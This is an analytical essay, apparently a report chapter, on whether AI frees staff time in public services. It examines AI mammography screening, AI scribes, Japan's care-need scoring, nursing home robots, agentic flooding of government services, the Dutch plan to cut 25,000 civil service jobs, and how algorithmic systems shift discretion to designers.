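In many breast screening programs, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, although most show no cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German program, explains that programs are short of radiologists and that new guidelines recommend screening more age groups.

The best evidence that AI can take over some of this reading comes from a Swedish trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Without AI, two radiologists read each examination. With AI, software first scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the examinations that scored 9 or less,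 and two read those that scored 10, so the software never cleared a woman by itself.

An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found that this reduced the number of readings by 44.3%. The figure follows almost directly from the design. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, so an examination needed on average

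0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings

instead of two, or 45% fewer. The saving in hours may be smaller, because the examinations that still get two readers are probably the harder ones. At the interim stage, radiologists also recalled slightly more women for further tests with AI (2.2%) than without it (2.0%), as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, and each recall takes staff time.

Fewer readings would be a poor bargain if radiologists missed more cancers. The main test was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the counts:

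| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers aimed only to show that AI didn't raise the rate by more than 20%. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so AI narrowly passed this test.

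Most of the improvement in the share of cancers found comes from cancers that, in the group screened without AI, nobody discovered within the two years. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up later. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its share would still have been 338/(338 + 93), or 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers found at screening would have become dangerous later, so finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm, and treating those doesn't help the patient. Researchers can't tell them apart with only two years of follow-up.

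Other countries have also reported good results, though mostly from weaker study designs. When Denmark introduced AI into breast screening, detection rose, false positives fell and the reading workload dropped by 33.5%. In South Korea's national program, AI support raised detection by 13.8%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. But only one radiologist reads each mammogram there, so there is no second reading to eliminate, and AI can improve screening without freeing up any radiologists.

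### Writing the notes

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Doctors often say scribes save them a lot of time, but controlled studies find smaller savings.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial that randomly assigned 238 American physicians to use Microsoft's scribe, a competing product called Nabla, or neither. Nabla reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while Microsoft's scribe made no clear difference. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, but the control group also got 18 seconds faster. Nabla therefore saved about 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes in a day with 20 patients.

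The effect was small partly because doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, Nabla saved about 78 seconds per recorded visit (23/0.295). That is close to the 73 seconds per patient that *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found in a hospital where doctors used a scribe for 18% of emergency patients. Heavier use might save several times as much, unless doctors were already choosing the visits where a scribe helps most.

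The largest comparison of AI scribes covers 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, including 1,809 who adopted them. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that Rotenstein and colleagues compared changes in working time between adopters and non-adopters. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation but only 13.4 fewer minutes on electronic records overall, so some of the time saved on notes may have gone into other parts of the record. Adopters saw about one extra patient every two weeks, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*.

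AI scribes may help doctors more by reducing exhaustion than by saving time. Physicians with either product reported somewhat less exhaustion in the two-month trial. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes another randomized trial, with 66 clinicians in Wisconsin, which also found less exhaustion but no significant rise in professional fulfillment. If less exhausted doctors retire later, that could matter more to an aging country than saving eight minutes a day, but trials of a few months are too short to show whether they do.

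*Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that an AI scribe in a Dutch-speaking clinic changed the stomach drug pantoprazole to *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and the heart drug nebivolol to a statement that the patient reported having no fun. Any doctor would notice those errors, but a more dangerous draft included advice to continue chemotherapy for a heart patient who had only described an earlier cancer. Physicians in the two-month trial said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" and reported one mild adverse event.

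These results come mostly from software of 2024 and 2025. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, so doctors would spend less time correcting drafts. But writing the note takes up only part of a visit. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation of primary care visits, scribes cut documentation time by 69% but didn't significantly shorten the visits overall.

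### How Japan measures the need for care

Japan has used a statistical score to ration long-term care since 2000, long before the current wave of AI. Suppose a widow applies for care insurance. An assessor visits her and answers 74 questions about her body, memory, behavior and daily life. A program then sends her answers, and a few from her doctor, through a set of branching rules that estimate how many minutes of help she needs. It does this separately for eight kinds of help, including eating, moving, using the toilet and coping with the behavioral symptoms of dementia. The total determines her provisional level, as a 2025 health ministry overview shows:

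| Estimated minutes | Level |
|---|---|
| Under 25 | Not eligible |
| 25 to 32 | Support 1 |
| 32 to 50 | Support 2 or care 1 |
| 50 to 70 | Care 2 |
| 70 to 90 | Care 3 |
| 90 to 110 | Care 4 |
| 110 or more | Care 5 |

The care level caps how much home care the insurance will pay for each month. Public long-stay nursing homes normally admit only people at care level 3 or above. If the widow's total is 68 minutes, she is two minutes short of level 3 and would not normally be admitted, even if a place were available.

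The committee of professionals then checks the computer's result against the doctor's opinion and the assessor's written notes, according to Hyogo prefecture's training slides. The committee can change the level before the municipality issues the decision.

The program applies fixed rules derived from data on people surveyed in the past, so it is an old predictive model with legal force. The ministry based the current version on a fiscal 2006 survey of about 3,500 people in care facilities. It had also surveyed people living at home, but never used those results. In the first home survey, the time carers spent on people in similar condition varied so much with the carer and the home that the ministry couldn't calculate a sensible average.

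Critics say the score underrates the care needs of people with dementia who are still physically fit. A man who can walk and dress himself may need more supervision than one who can't leave his bed. In June 2024 the cabinet told the ministry to consider updating the data and to review the questions about dementia. The ministry planned a new survey of people using home and day care for the winter of 2025–26.

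The committees seem to correct part of this problem. Takahashi and colleagues (2026), who are developing an AI system for the committees with ministry funding, examined 1,366 cases from the city of Tsukuba in fiscal 2018. The committee left the computer's level unchanged in 1,167 cases, raised it in 196 and lowered it in three. Words such as "thief" and "shout" were especially common in the assessor's notes for the cases it raised. Some people with dementia accuse their families of stealing, and a score built around physical help captures this badly.

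### What AI could add

Japanese law gives municipalities 30 days to decide an application for long-term care. In fiscal 2024 they took 39.9 days on average and met the limit in 22.8% of cases, according to Takahashi and colleagues. The researchers want their system to flag cases where the committee may need to change the care level and to show the relevant evidence. The committee would still make the decision. No such system is in practical use yet.

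However, most of the time is spent outside committee discussion. A 2025 report on a pilot in Oita and Beppu found that doctors typically wrote their opinions within a day or two of getting the request, but the opinions took about two weeks to reach the city. Complete files then waited about 14 days for a committee meeting in Oita and 21 in Beppu, partly because the cities mailed the papers to committee members in advance.

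The pilot replaced some of this post with electronic transfer and used no AI. The average time from application to decision fell by 2.2 days in Oita, to 32.4, and by 8.0 days in Beppu, to 29.9. Beppu had also given its assessors a digital form. The pilot lasted less than seven weeks, and Beppu compared hospitals that took part with hospitals that didn't, so the difference may partly be due to participating hospitals being better organized. Still, holding committee meetings more often could save a week, compared with the minutes that a model would save by halving the committee's discussion time.

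AI could help more with writing and reading documents. Takahashi and colleagues tested five models on a mock two-page doctor's opinion. Two commercial models read every handwritten tick correctly and about 93% to 94% of the handwritten text. The best model that a city could run on its own computers read 78% of the text. The team considers commercial cloud services unsuitable because the forms contain sensitive health data. Yet Isesaki city's care insurance office suggests that assessors transcribe their visits on a phone and use NotebookLM, Google's online assistant, to organize the notes. These positions are difficult to reconcile unless the assessors first remove everything that could identify the applicant.

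After certification, a care manager draws up a weekly plan of services. An AI assistant could also draft this plan, and if that saved the care manager an hour, she might spend it visiting clients.

### Who sets the cut-off?

Japan's health ministry sets the cut-offs in minutes by ordinance, under a law passed by parliament. Anyone can look them up, and a minister has to answer for them, so they are fairly acceptable by the test for technocratic rule set out earlier. Less visible choices include whose care to time, how to count supervision and which questions to ask, and experts make many of them. These choices, like the cut-offs, determine whether a confused but mobile man is placed at level 1 or level 3. After complaints about the 2009 revision, a review panel recommended taking enough time to consult and inform people before changing the method again.

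A further cut-off determines who gets a full committee review. Since 2018, committees have been able to simplify their review of renewals if the computer gives the same level as last time and several other conditions hold. One is that the score isn't within three minutes of the next level up, so the widow with 68 minutes would get a full review. The national rules set these conditions, and each municipality, which is also the insurer, can add stricter ones.

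Takahashi and colleagues want to extend the simplified review. They would accept a criterion if at least 95% of the people who meet it would keep the level the computer assigned, and if it lets through fewer than 5% of the cases that a full committee would change. In Tsukuba, the committee raised the level in about 143 of every 1,000 cases. At that rate, missing 5% would leave about seven people per 1,000 with less care than a full review would have given them. That may be acceptable in exchange for faster decisions for everyone else, but it is a choice about rationing, and so far the thresholds are only researchers' proposals. A ministry should have to defend them, as it defends the minutes, before it adopts them.

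With mammograms, the score rations a second radiologist rather than treatment. The Swedish researchers chose 10 as the cut-off, but the manufacturer's software determines which images score 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the same product on Norwegian data. The older version gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. This update was an improvement. It also changed which women would get a second reader without anyone in the health service touching the cut-off. A screening program can guard against a worse update by testing each version on its own past images before switching. (Dependence on a supplier can go much further, as with Palantir's contract for a data platform in the English health service.)

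### Robots in nursing homes

The hours that AI saves in screening are of little use to a nursing home. In the Swedish trial, AI saved roughly 47,000 readings. If a reading takes a minute, that is about 780 hours, or half a year of one radiologist's work. This helps a hospital that can't find a radiologist, but radiologists don't do the work that nursing homes need, such as bathing patients.

Robots come closer to addressing the staff shortage. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) found that 26% of 857 Japanese nursing homes had at least one robot in 2017. The official definition of a robot is broad. The most common type, found in 14.9% of homes, was a monitoring system that alerts staff when a resident has fallen or got out of bed. Only 7.7% of homes had robots that help staff lift people.

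Well-run nursing homes may be better at both buying equipment and keeping staff, so simply comparing homes with and without robots could mislead. The researchers therefore used differences in subsidies between prefectures. Some planned to subsidize many robots per home and others none, for reasons that seemed unrelated to their labor markets. If homes in the generous prefectures had more robots and more staff, the robots were probably the cause, provided that the subsidies affected staffing only through the robots.

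By this method, adopting robots increased the number of care workers by 28% and of nurses by 39%. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble retaining staff. Turnover among care workers was lower too, but not significantly. All the additional staff were on non-regular contracts, which are often part-time.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. The simple comparison showed only 3% to 8% more staff. The researchers suggest that this comparison understates the effect because homes that struggle to hire are more eager to buy robots. But the subsidy was usually worth at most ¥100,000 per robot, about $1,000, and it seems unlikely that a bed sensor or two leads a home with 42 care workers to take on 12 more. Prefectures that were keen on robots may also have helped nursing homes in other ways, although the researchers controlled for subsidies for recruitment and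 better facilities.

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that robots save labor. The survey counted employees, not their hours, so homes may have split the same work among more part-timers. If total hours did rise, the homes used more labor for about the same number of residents, because they were already nearly full. The extra labor is good for residents and staff, but it helps a country that needs 570,000 more care workers only if robots attract people who wouldn't otherwise work in care or keep those who would have left.

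The retention result is therefore more important than the hiring result, and it is plausible. Care work often causes back pain, and in a separate survey of more than 700 managers, over 85% agreed that lifting robots reduce the physical strain on staff. The managers had chosen the equipment, though, and care workers might have answered differently. A 2021 version of the study found that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses. The researchers considered this consistent with a lighter burden of care, but some nurses may prefer the higher pay.

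Robots may improve the quality of care. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston followed homes over time and found that those with robots restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers, which are sores caused by lying still too long. Staff also shifted some effort to tasks that need human touch. But in a summary of the research, Lee and colleagues report that robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls.

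The robots of 2017 were simple, and newer ones can do more. To find out whether they ease the shortage, researchers would need to record staff hours per resident alongside falls and pressure ulcers. If hours drop and residents do at least as well, the same number of care workers can look after more people, but if hours drop and residents do worse, the home has cut care.

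## Whether saved hours become restored services

An office can save hours without serving anyone better. A widow waiting for a decision on her care level gains nothing if her assessor writes up the visit faster but the file then sits in the same queue for the committee. The savings also have to be large enough to matter, and many of those reported so far look small when spread over a whole working week.

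### From one task to the whole week

The time a tool frees depends on how much of the work it affects:

time freed = share of work affected × saving on that work

In the French trial, the assistant cut the time spent on writing and summarizing by an average of about 14%. If these tasks fill 30% of an official's 40-hour week, the assistant frees 0.30 × 14% = 4.2% of the week, or about 100 minutes. If the official also spends half an hour a week checking drafts, and the trial didn't count that time, the saving falls to about 70 minutes.

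The shrinking office described in the section on aging had to cut its time per case by 27%. A saving of 14% wouldn't be enough even if the assistant helped with every task. If it helps with only 30% of the work, it would have to cut the time spent on that part by 90% (0.27/0.30).

The same formula can be used to check forecasts. The Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024 that AI could partly automate over 40% of public sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). If those tasks take up 40% of workers' time, AI would have to halve the time spent on them, a saving more than three times what the French assistant achieved.

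A saving of 4.2% is also hard to move to another service. It takes 24 officials to free one full-time post, so a town hall with ten clerks frees less than half a post, a few minutes at a time. The clerks may use those minutes to answer another letter or write the same letter more carefully, but the town can't use them to staff the care office.

AI agents that complete whole cases could free far more time. Suppose an office has 60 simple claims that take 30 minutes each and 40 difficult ones that take 90 minutes each, or 90 hours of work. An agent that completes the simple claims frees 30 hours, or 33%, more than the 27% the office needs. If an official has to spend ten minutes checking each of the agent's decisions, the saving drops to 22%, which is too little. If she checks only one in five, the saving is 31%, which is enough.

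There is still no evidence that saved hours become restored services. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, write that comprehensive use of agents in government has no precedent. They think it could greatly increase the number of cases an office handles, because agencies tend to document their rules well, but they note that the law often forbids fully automated decisions. Rule-based software has also already automated some of the easiest cases. Trelleborg's program, for example, decided about three in ten applications for social assistance without a language model.

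### Checking, queues and old computers

Checking AI drafts takes up the time of experienced officials, whom an aging office can least spare. Suppose a junior official used to draft a letter in 30 minutes and a senior official checked and signed it in five. Now an AI assistant produces the draft, the junior official spends three minutes on it, and the senior official needs ten because she can no longer rely on the junior having thought it through. The total time per letter falls from 35 minutes to 13, but she can sign only six letters an hour instead of twelve. If letters were already waiting for her signature, the office now sends out fewer of them.

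A service can't move faster than its slowest step. If a benefits office can prepare 100 objections a week and its panel can hear 80, an AI assistant that helps the office prepare 150 still leaves it deciding 80, with more files waiting for a hearing instead of for preparation. Joop's *Eric van der Burg (VVD) wil minder transparante overheid* points out that people wait a long time for the Dutch benefits agency UWV to reassess their disabilities. A reassessment needs a doctor, so freeing a clerk's time helps only if the clerk can take over some of the doctor's paperwork.

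Paper records and old computer systems also limit savings. An assistant can't summarize a file that exists only on paper, and in February 2025 almost 10% of English health trusts still had no electronic patient records, The Straits Times reports. Where records are digital but the systems don't connect, officials have to copy data into the assistant and paste the result back. Replacing those systems takes money and staff time, and the savings come years later.

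### When the public uses AI too

New demand can easily cancel a small gain. If an assistant cuts the time per case by 4.2%, a 4.4% rise in cases uses up all the time saved. The public has AI tools too, and Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for when those tools cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to government that strains a service.

They looked for such surges in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from tax to public consultations. A language model suggested 2,288 services to investigate. The researchers kept a case only if it met three conditions:

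- AI could plausibly make requests to the service easier.
- There was evidence that demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation.
- A government source or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI.

84 cases from 11 jurisdictions passed, and the third condition excluded the most candidates. Officials themselves cited AI in 58 of the 84. Courts and legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases. In 87% of cases, people used language models to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests became more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42.

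Some of Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, according to the legal news site LTO, which Schmitz and colleagues cite. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. With the same number of judges, a court with 55% more cases has 35% less time for each, and longer submissions take more time to read.

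The researchers make no causal claims, and their method can't show how common flooding is or how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 of the cases include yearly volumes, and some of those volumes began rising before ChatGPT existed. The researchers argue that any other explanation would require many separate agencies to have made the same mistake. But the agencies' judgments aren't fully independent, because officials read the same news and are more comfortable blaming a backlog on AI than on understaffing or an unpopular new rule. The search probably missed many cases, though, because AI use is easier to spot in a forty-page complaint full of legal phrases than in a neatly completed online form.

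More requests can also mean that an office is reaching more of the people the law was meant to help. This would be the case if software helped older Germans claim the pension top-up that most eligible people miss out on. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that people who sue in the social courts now have a better chance of winning. But if the same share wins as before, 55% more people are winning, so the courts may be helping more people get what they are owed even if the queue is longer.

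The researchers propose a matrix of 13 factors for judging which services are at risk. Some affect how likely flooding is, such as how capable and accessible AI agents are, how much effort an application used to take and how much an applicant stands to gain. Others affect how much harm flooding does, such as the service's spare capacity, its legal duties to respond and whether its budget assumes that many people won't apply.

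The German top-up would score high on several of these because it pays monthly, requires a lot of paperwork, needs an office decision on every claim, and has not been claimed by most of the people entitled to it. Dutch child benefit would score low because each child can have only one claim and the agency already prepares it. The matrix is based largely on theory and past surges, and nobody has yet tested whether it predicts which services will come under strain. The researchers consider the strain so far moderate and think an acute collapse is unlikely.

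### Fees or more capacity

Governments can respond to a surge in requests by discouraging them or by handling them better. Across the 84 cases, they introduced AI tools in 21, made requests harder to submit in 14 and made small changes to the service in 13. Australia considered bringing back fees for requests for government documents, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments on an energy plan.

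Fees are quick to introduce and usually reduce the number of objections, but they deter the wrong people because they select for the size of a claim rather than its merit. Suppose an objection costs €30. A pensioner with a 25% chance of recovering €100 can expect €25, so she doesn't object. A property owner with a 5% chance of saving €1,000 can expect €50, so he does, although his case is much weaker. The fee is also hardest on people who don't have €30 to spare, and it doesn't shorten the 4,000-page submissions of those who pay.

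Adding capacity avoids these problems but takes longer. An agency can redesign its forms, use digital identity to limit how many requests each person makes, pay some benefits without an application, or use agents of its own. Much of this requires new law or cooperation between agencies. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments that haven't prepared to fall back on fees and other obstacles, because nothing else will be ready in time. They recommend that governments check now which services are exposed, add digital identity to those, and clarify which responses are legal.

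The choice also matters for democracy. Some governments tolerate complicated procedures, or deliberately maintain them, because they keep claims down. Britain's welfare department bases its benefit budgets on how many people claimed in the past. If AI helps the remaining eligible people to claim, parliament has to fund the extra claims or openly reduce the benefit. New obstacles would let a government avoid that debate and keep saving money when people give up.

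### The Dutch plan to cut 25,000 jobs

The Netherlands plans to take much of the gain as savings before it knows how large the gain is. On October 26, 2026, Eric van der Burg, the state secretary responsible for government efficiency, sent parliament the government's *Voortgangsbrief Slagvaardige Overheid* (2026), a progress letter that promises a simpler, smarter and smaller state. The government wants to save €900 million in 2027, rising to €3.5 billion a year from 2035, which it says amounts to about 25,000 full-time jobs.

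The Dutch central government had a record 160,000 officials at the end of 2025, 41% more than in 2018, according to The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026). Cutting 25,000 jobs would remove 16% of them, or 15% if the total is 168,000, as the Dutch news agency ANP reports. Police and defense are among the exempt areas. Ministries, inspectorates and the agencies that carry out policy will lose the most, and some departments could shrink by 45% or even 60%.

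AI is only one part of the plan, and the least developed. The cabinet will present its AI goals in the first quarter of 2027, according to *Netherlands to cut 25,000 government jobs as it turns to AI* (Stan, 2026), and the details of the cuts will follow in the spring budget update. Dagblad010's *Aantal rijksambtenaren moet komende jaren met 25.000 dalen* (2026) reports that Van der Burg expects the biggest gains to come from simpler policy with fewer exceptions. Parliament would then have to decide which groups lose their exceptions.

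Van der Burg also cited non-binding motions in which parliament asked the cabinet to raise government productivity by 20% through AI. If AI delivered the full 20%, the remaining 135,000 officials would do the work of 162,000 (135,000 × 1.2), about 1% more than the state does today. If the caseload grew by 10%, as in the earlier example, the state would fall 8% short. With the 4.2% gain from the French-style assistant, the officials would do the work of about 141,000, and simpler rules would have to remove the work of another 19,000 to meet today's caseload.

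The cuts would therefore use up almost all of the gain even if AI met parliament's target. Another government could choose differently. France, for example, is giving all its public sector workers an AI assistant but has said it won't accept AI that replaces civil servants.

There is still a serious case for a smaller Dutch state. In the interior ministry's letter of June 26, *Modernisering van de overheid* (2026), Van der Burg wrote that the civil service had grown strongly without people noticing better results. In 2023, half of the posts in the core ministries were overhead, meaning management and internal services, and he wants to bring that down toward 35%. A ministry with 50 people in overhead and 50 doing other work could get there by cutting 23 overhead posts, and the public might never notice that its staff had shrunk by 23%.

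But that calculation covers only the core ministries. Van Trigt (2026) reports in *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg* that a large part of the savings has to come from the agencies that deal with the public. Van der Burg told Van Trigt that the government has to invest before it can save, and that trust grows when people feel the state delivers. The savings target starts in 2027, the year the AI plan is due, which leaves little time for the investment to pay off. The Dutch government had already warned that an earlier target of €1.4 billion a year might affect services.

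A shortage of workers is another reason for the plan. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it had set an earlier savings target partly because its own staff was aging. In May 2026, Van der Burg wrote in *Vragen van het lid Kisteman* (2026) that shrinking the civil service was not an end in itself and that scarce workers should go where they contribute directly, such as education, care and public services. The plan removes about 2,800 posts a year, less than 2% of the total, so retirements and ordinary departures might cover most of the cuts. But retiring officials don't move into care or education, so those sectors gain workers only if younger people who would have joined a ministry choose them instead. The government hasn't said how it would bring that about.

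The plan would also make it harder for the state to find out whether the plan has worked. The government wants fewer advisory bodies than its current 28 permanent councils and about 150 committees, and far fewer policy evaluations than the current 400 or so a year. Some of the evaluations surely overlap or go unread, and writing them takes officials' time. But the government would be evaluating less just as it bets heavily on AI whose effects on services nobody has measured. Van der Burg accepts in the June letter that fewer internal checks will mean more risk.

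Earlier attempts to cut the civil service give reason to doubt that saved hours will become restored services. EenVandaag's *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?* (2026) reports that every Dutch cabinet since Ruud Lubbers took office in 1982 has wanted such cuts. ING's chief economist, Marieke Blom, notes that more hiring followed previous cuts and that AI-written complaints could create new work.

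Members of parliament were skeptical too. In a debate in early November, Mohammed Mohandis of the left-wing party PRO called the letter an empty shell with only a number in it, and two smaller parties agreed, according to Dagblad010's *Stevige kritiek vanuit Kamer op plan voor minder ambtenaren* (2026). PRO then asked whether the education ministry's staff budget would fall by 30%, as a newspaper had reported. Letschert and Tielen (2026) told parliament in *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van de leden Moorman, Abdi, Tseggai, Westerveld en Mohandis* that the ministry had postponed its answer until December 17 at the latest.

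By the next debate, a large majority wanted a more effective government, but several members said they didn't know what that meant. Several were open to using AI to lighten officials' workload, two of them only if people could still reach a human. Mohandis asked what the government would stop doing with fewer officials. Van der Burg said his main task was to save €3.5 billion, as Dagblad010's *Kamer wil slagvaardige overheid, wat dat betekent niet duidelijk* (2026) reports.

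On the evidence so far, the plan is a budget cut that AI may make less painful, and any restored capacity would be a by-product. The outcome could still be better if simpler rules remove enough work. Van der Burg has promised progress reports every April and October, covering the number of rules scrapped, staff, office space, money saved and what the public notices. His list doesn't include waiting times or error rates at the tax and benefits agencies. Those agencies would need to record both before the first posts are cut so that parliament has a baseline for the later figures.

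## How discretion moves from officials to system designers

If AI lets the Dutch government manage with 25,000 fewer people, somebody still has to make the choices those people used to make. An official uses discretion when judging whether a student's parents can afford to help with the fees. When a program replaces that official, the discretion passes to whoever defined "can afford" for the program, and that person may never meet a student.

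### Street, screen and system

The standard account of this shift is more than twenty years old and concerns ordinary software, not AI. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described three forms that large Dutch agencies had taken as they computerized:

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the computer does | Stores data | Assesses the case | Carries out the whole process |
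| What officials do in each case | Decide it | Enter data, perhaps accept or reject the result | Nothing, unless someone objects |
| Key staff | Caseworkers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion the law leaves officials | A lot | Little | None |

Dutch student grants went through all three. At first, officials judged whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough, and they often knew the students personally. They sometimes had to guess a shopkeeper's income, and they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided the student could pay for his own education. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A detailed new law in 1986 replaced these officials with staff who typed in forms, and students later began entering the data themselves.

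Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign was missing. Under the new system, a camera photographs the number plate and a collection agency sends a fixed fine. The law no longer allows a reduction for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to agencies that decide thousands of similar cases. Those decisions are easiest to automate if the law has an if-then form, and much harder if it only lists interests for an official to weigh. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

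They worried that in a system-level bureaucracy, designers in effect write rules but don't answer to parliament for them. They also worried that a program that allows no exceptions can be arbitrary, because it leaves out facts that any sensible person would consider. They proposed that parliament review how an agency plans to turn a new law into software, that agencies publish their decision trees, and that people with unusual circumstances be able to put their case to an official. In the two Dutch cases, politicians had approved the legal changes and the spending on computers, but had never openly debated whether they wanted this kind of agency.

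In a 2020 update, *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens report that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit claims in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Germany automates a far smaller share of its tax assessments, so the shift depends on more than the available technology.

The update also found that technical staff had gained influence. The agency that collects traffic fines had put a small group of software developers in a separate building and left them to think up improvements. Data analysts, a new profession in these agencies, look for patterns that suggest whom to check for fraud or when a debt collector is worth sending. Neither group has formal authority, since a manager or minister still has to approve their proposals. But a manager who sees only the finished proposal won't know which alternatives the developers rejected.

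### How two words become code

Suppose parliament gives a monthly supplement to pensioners who "live alone". The retired woman from the earlier examples applies, and her son sleeps on her sofa three nights a week. An official would ask a few questions and make up her mind. A program needs an answer in advance for everybody, and several people contribute to it. The details here are invented:

| Step | Who decides | What they choose | Who wrongly loses out |
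|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament | "Lives alone" | Nobody yet |
| Specification | The agency's lawyers and analysts | No other adult lives at the address | A woman with a lodger, if parliament only had couples in mind |
| Data field | A data architect | The number of adults registered at the address | A woman whose son moved out but is still registered there |
| Code | A programmer, perhaps at a supplier | The number on the first day of the month | A woman whose son leaves on the second |
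| Default | The same programmer | If the register has no entry, she doesn't live alone | A woman in a building too new for the register |
| Threshold | A data analyst, with a manager's approval | Stop the payment at a risk score of 0.7 | An honest woman who uses a lot of water |

In the finished system, a pensioner "lives alone" if the register shows exactly one adult at her address on the first of the month and she doesn't use too much water. Each of these choices is defensible, and parliament might have made the same ones. The most worrying is the default value for missing data, because it determines whether the state or the pensioner loses out when a record is incomplete. A programmer may have picked it simply because the program needed some value to run.

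Courts can correct such choices, but only if someone sues. Bovens and Zouridis report that an administrative court rejected the way the designers of the Dutch student grant system had interpreted the rules on travel expenses when they turned them into an algorithm.

Reusing data makes the problem harder to spot. Zouridis and colleagues found that agencies used one another's data even when the definitions only roughly matched. In the two Dutch systems they examined, the decision rules were virtually impossible to trace. Even IT experts couldn't separate them from the rest of the software, which had grown over many years. The test for technocratic rule is who can see a value choice, and in these systems there may be nobody who can, including the agency.

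Designers can also limit discretion by removing an option from a menu. The US immigration enforcement agency uses software that recommends what to do with people the agency has arrested. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how the agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations without formal rulemaking. The paper cites an estimate that this halved the number of releases.

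Talbert's other example is less clear-cut. American disability examiners have to use a program that leads them through each claim and produces the official explanation of the decision. The Social Security Administration changed the program to stop examiners from basing decisions on one particular rule by mistake. Talbert treats this as an example of policy made through software, but the change may only have prevented errors. His more general concern is convincing. If the program leaves no place for a lawful argument, the argument won't appear in the file, and a judge reading the file won't know anything is missing.

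### Setting the threshold

The last row of the table deserves a closer look. Take a fraud model like the one in the section on benefits and apply it to 100,000 claimants, 2% of whom are cheating. The agency can choose between two thresholds:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats flagged | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) |
| Honest people flagged | 4,900 of 98,000 (5%) | 1,960 of 98,000 (2%) |
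| Cheats missed | 400 | 800 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 25% | 38% |

The lower threshold catches 400 more cheats and flags 2,940 more honest people, or about seven for each extra cheat. If catching a cheat saves €3,000 on average, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if a wrong flag costs the agency and the claimant together less than about €410 (3,000 × 400/2,940).

The effect of a threshold for flagging cases depends on whether a flag leads to a quick look at the file or a stopped payment. The analyst who sets the threshold may not know which will happen, and a different department may change the response later.

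Even using the €410 figure means assuming that money is the right measure. Some voters would accept more fraud to spare honest people an investigation, while others think every undetected cheat undermines the system. A better model would improve both columns, but somebody would still have to choose between them. That choice is a policy decision, which a minister should make and defend.

In an understaffed agency, the size of the workforce may determine the threshold instead. With 1,000 hours a year for checks, officials have about nine minutes per flag at the lower threshold and 19 at the higher one. A manager whose team can't keep up will want to raise the threshold, and will lower it again if the team grows. The balance between catching fraud and sparing honest people would then change as staff retire, without anyone having considered it.

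### The case for code

Automation arguably gives elected politicians more control over the administration. Parliament can't supervise thousands of officials, who interpret its laws differently and sometimes let their prejudices decide, as when they gave girls smaller grants because they could sew, a rule no parliament had voted for. If parliament raises an income limit from July 1, a program can apply the new limit to every claim that day, while officials would first need instructions and training.

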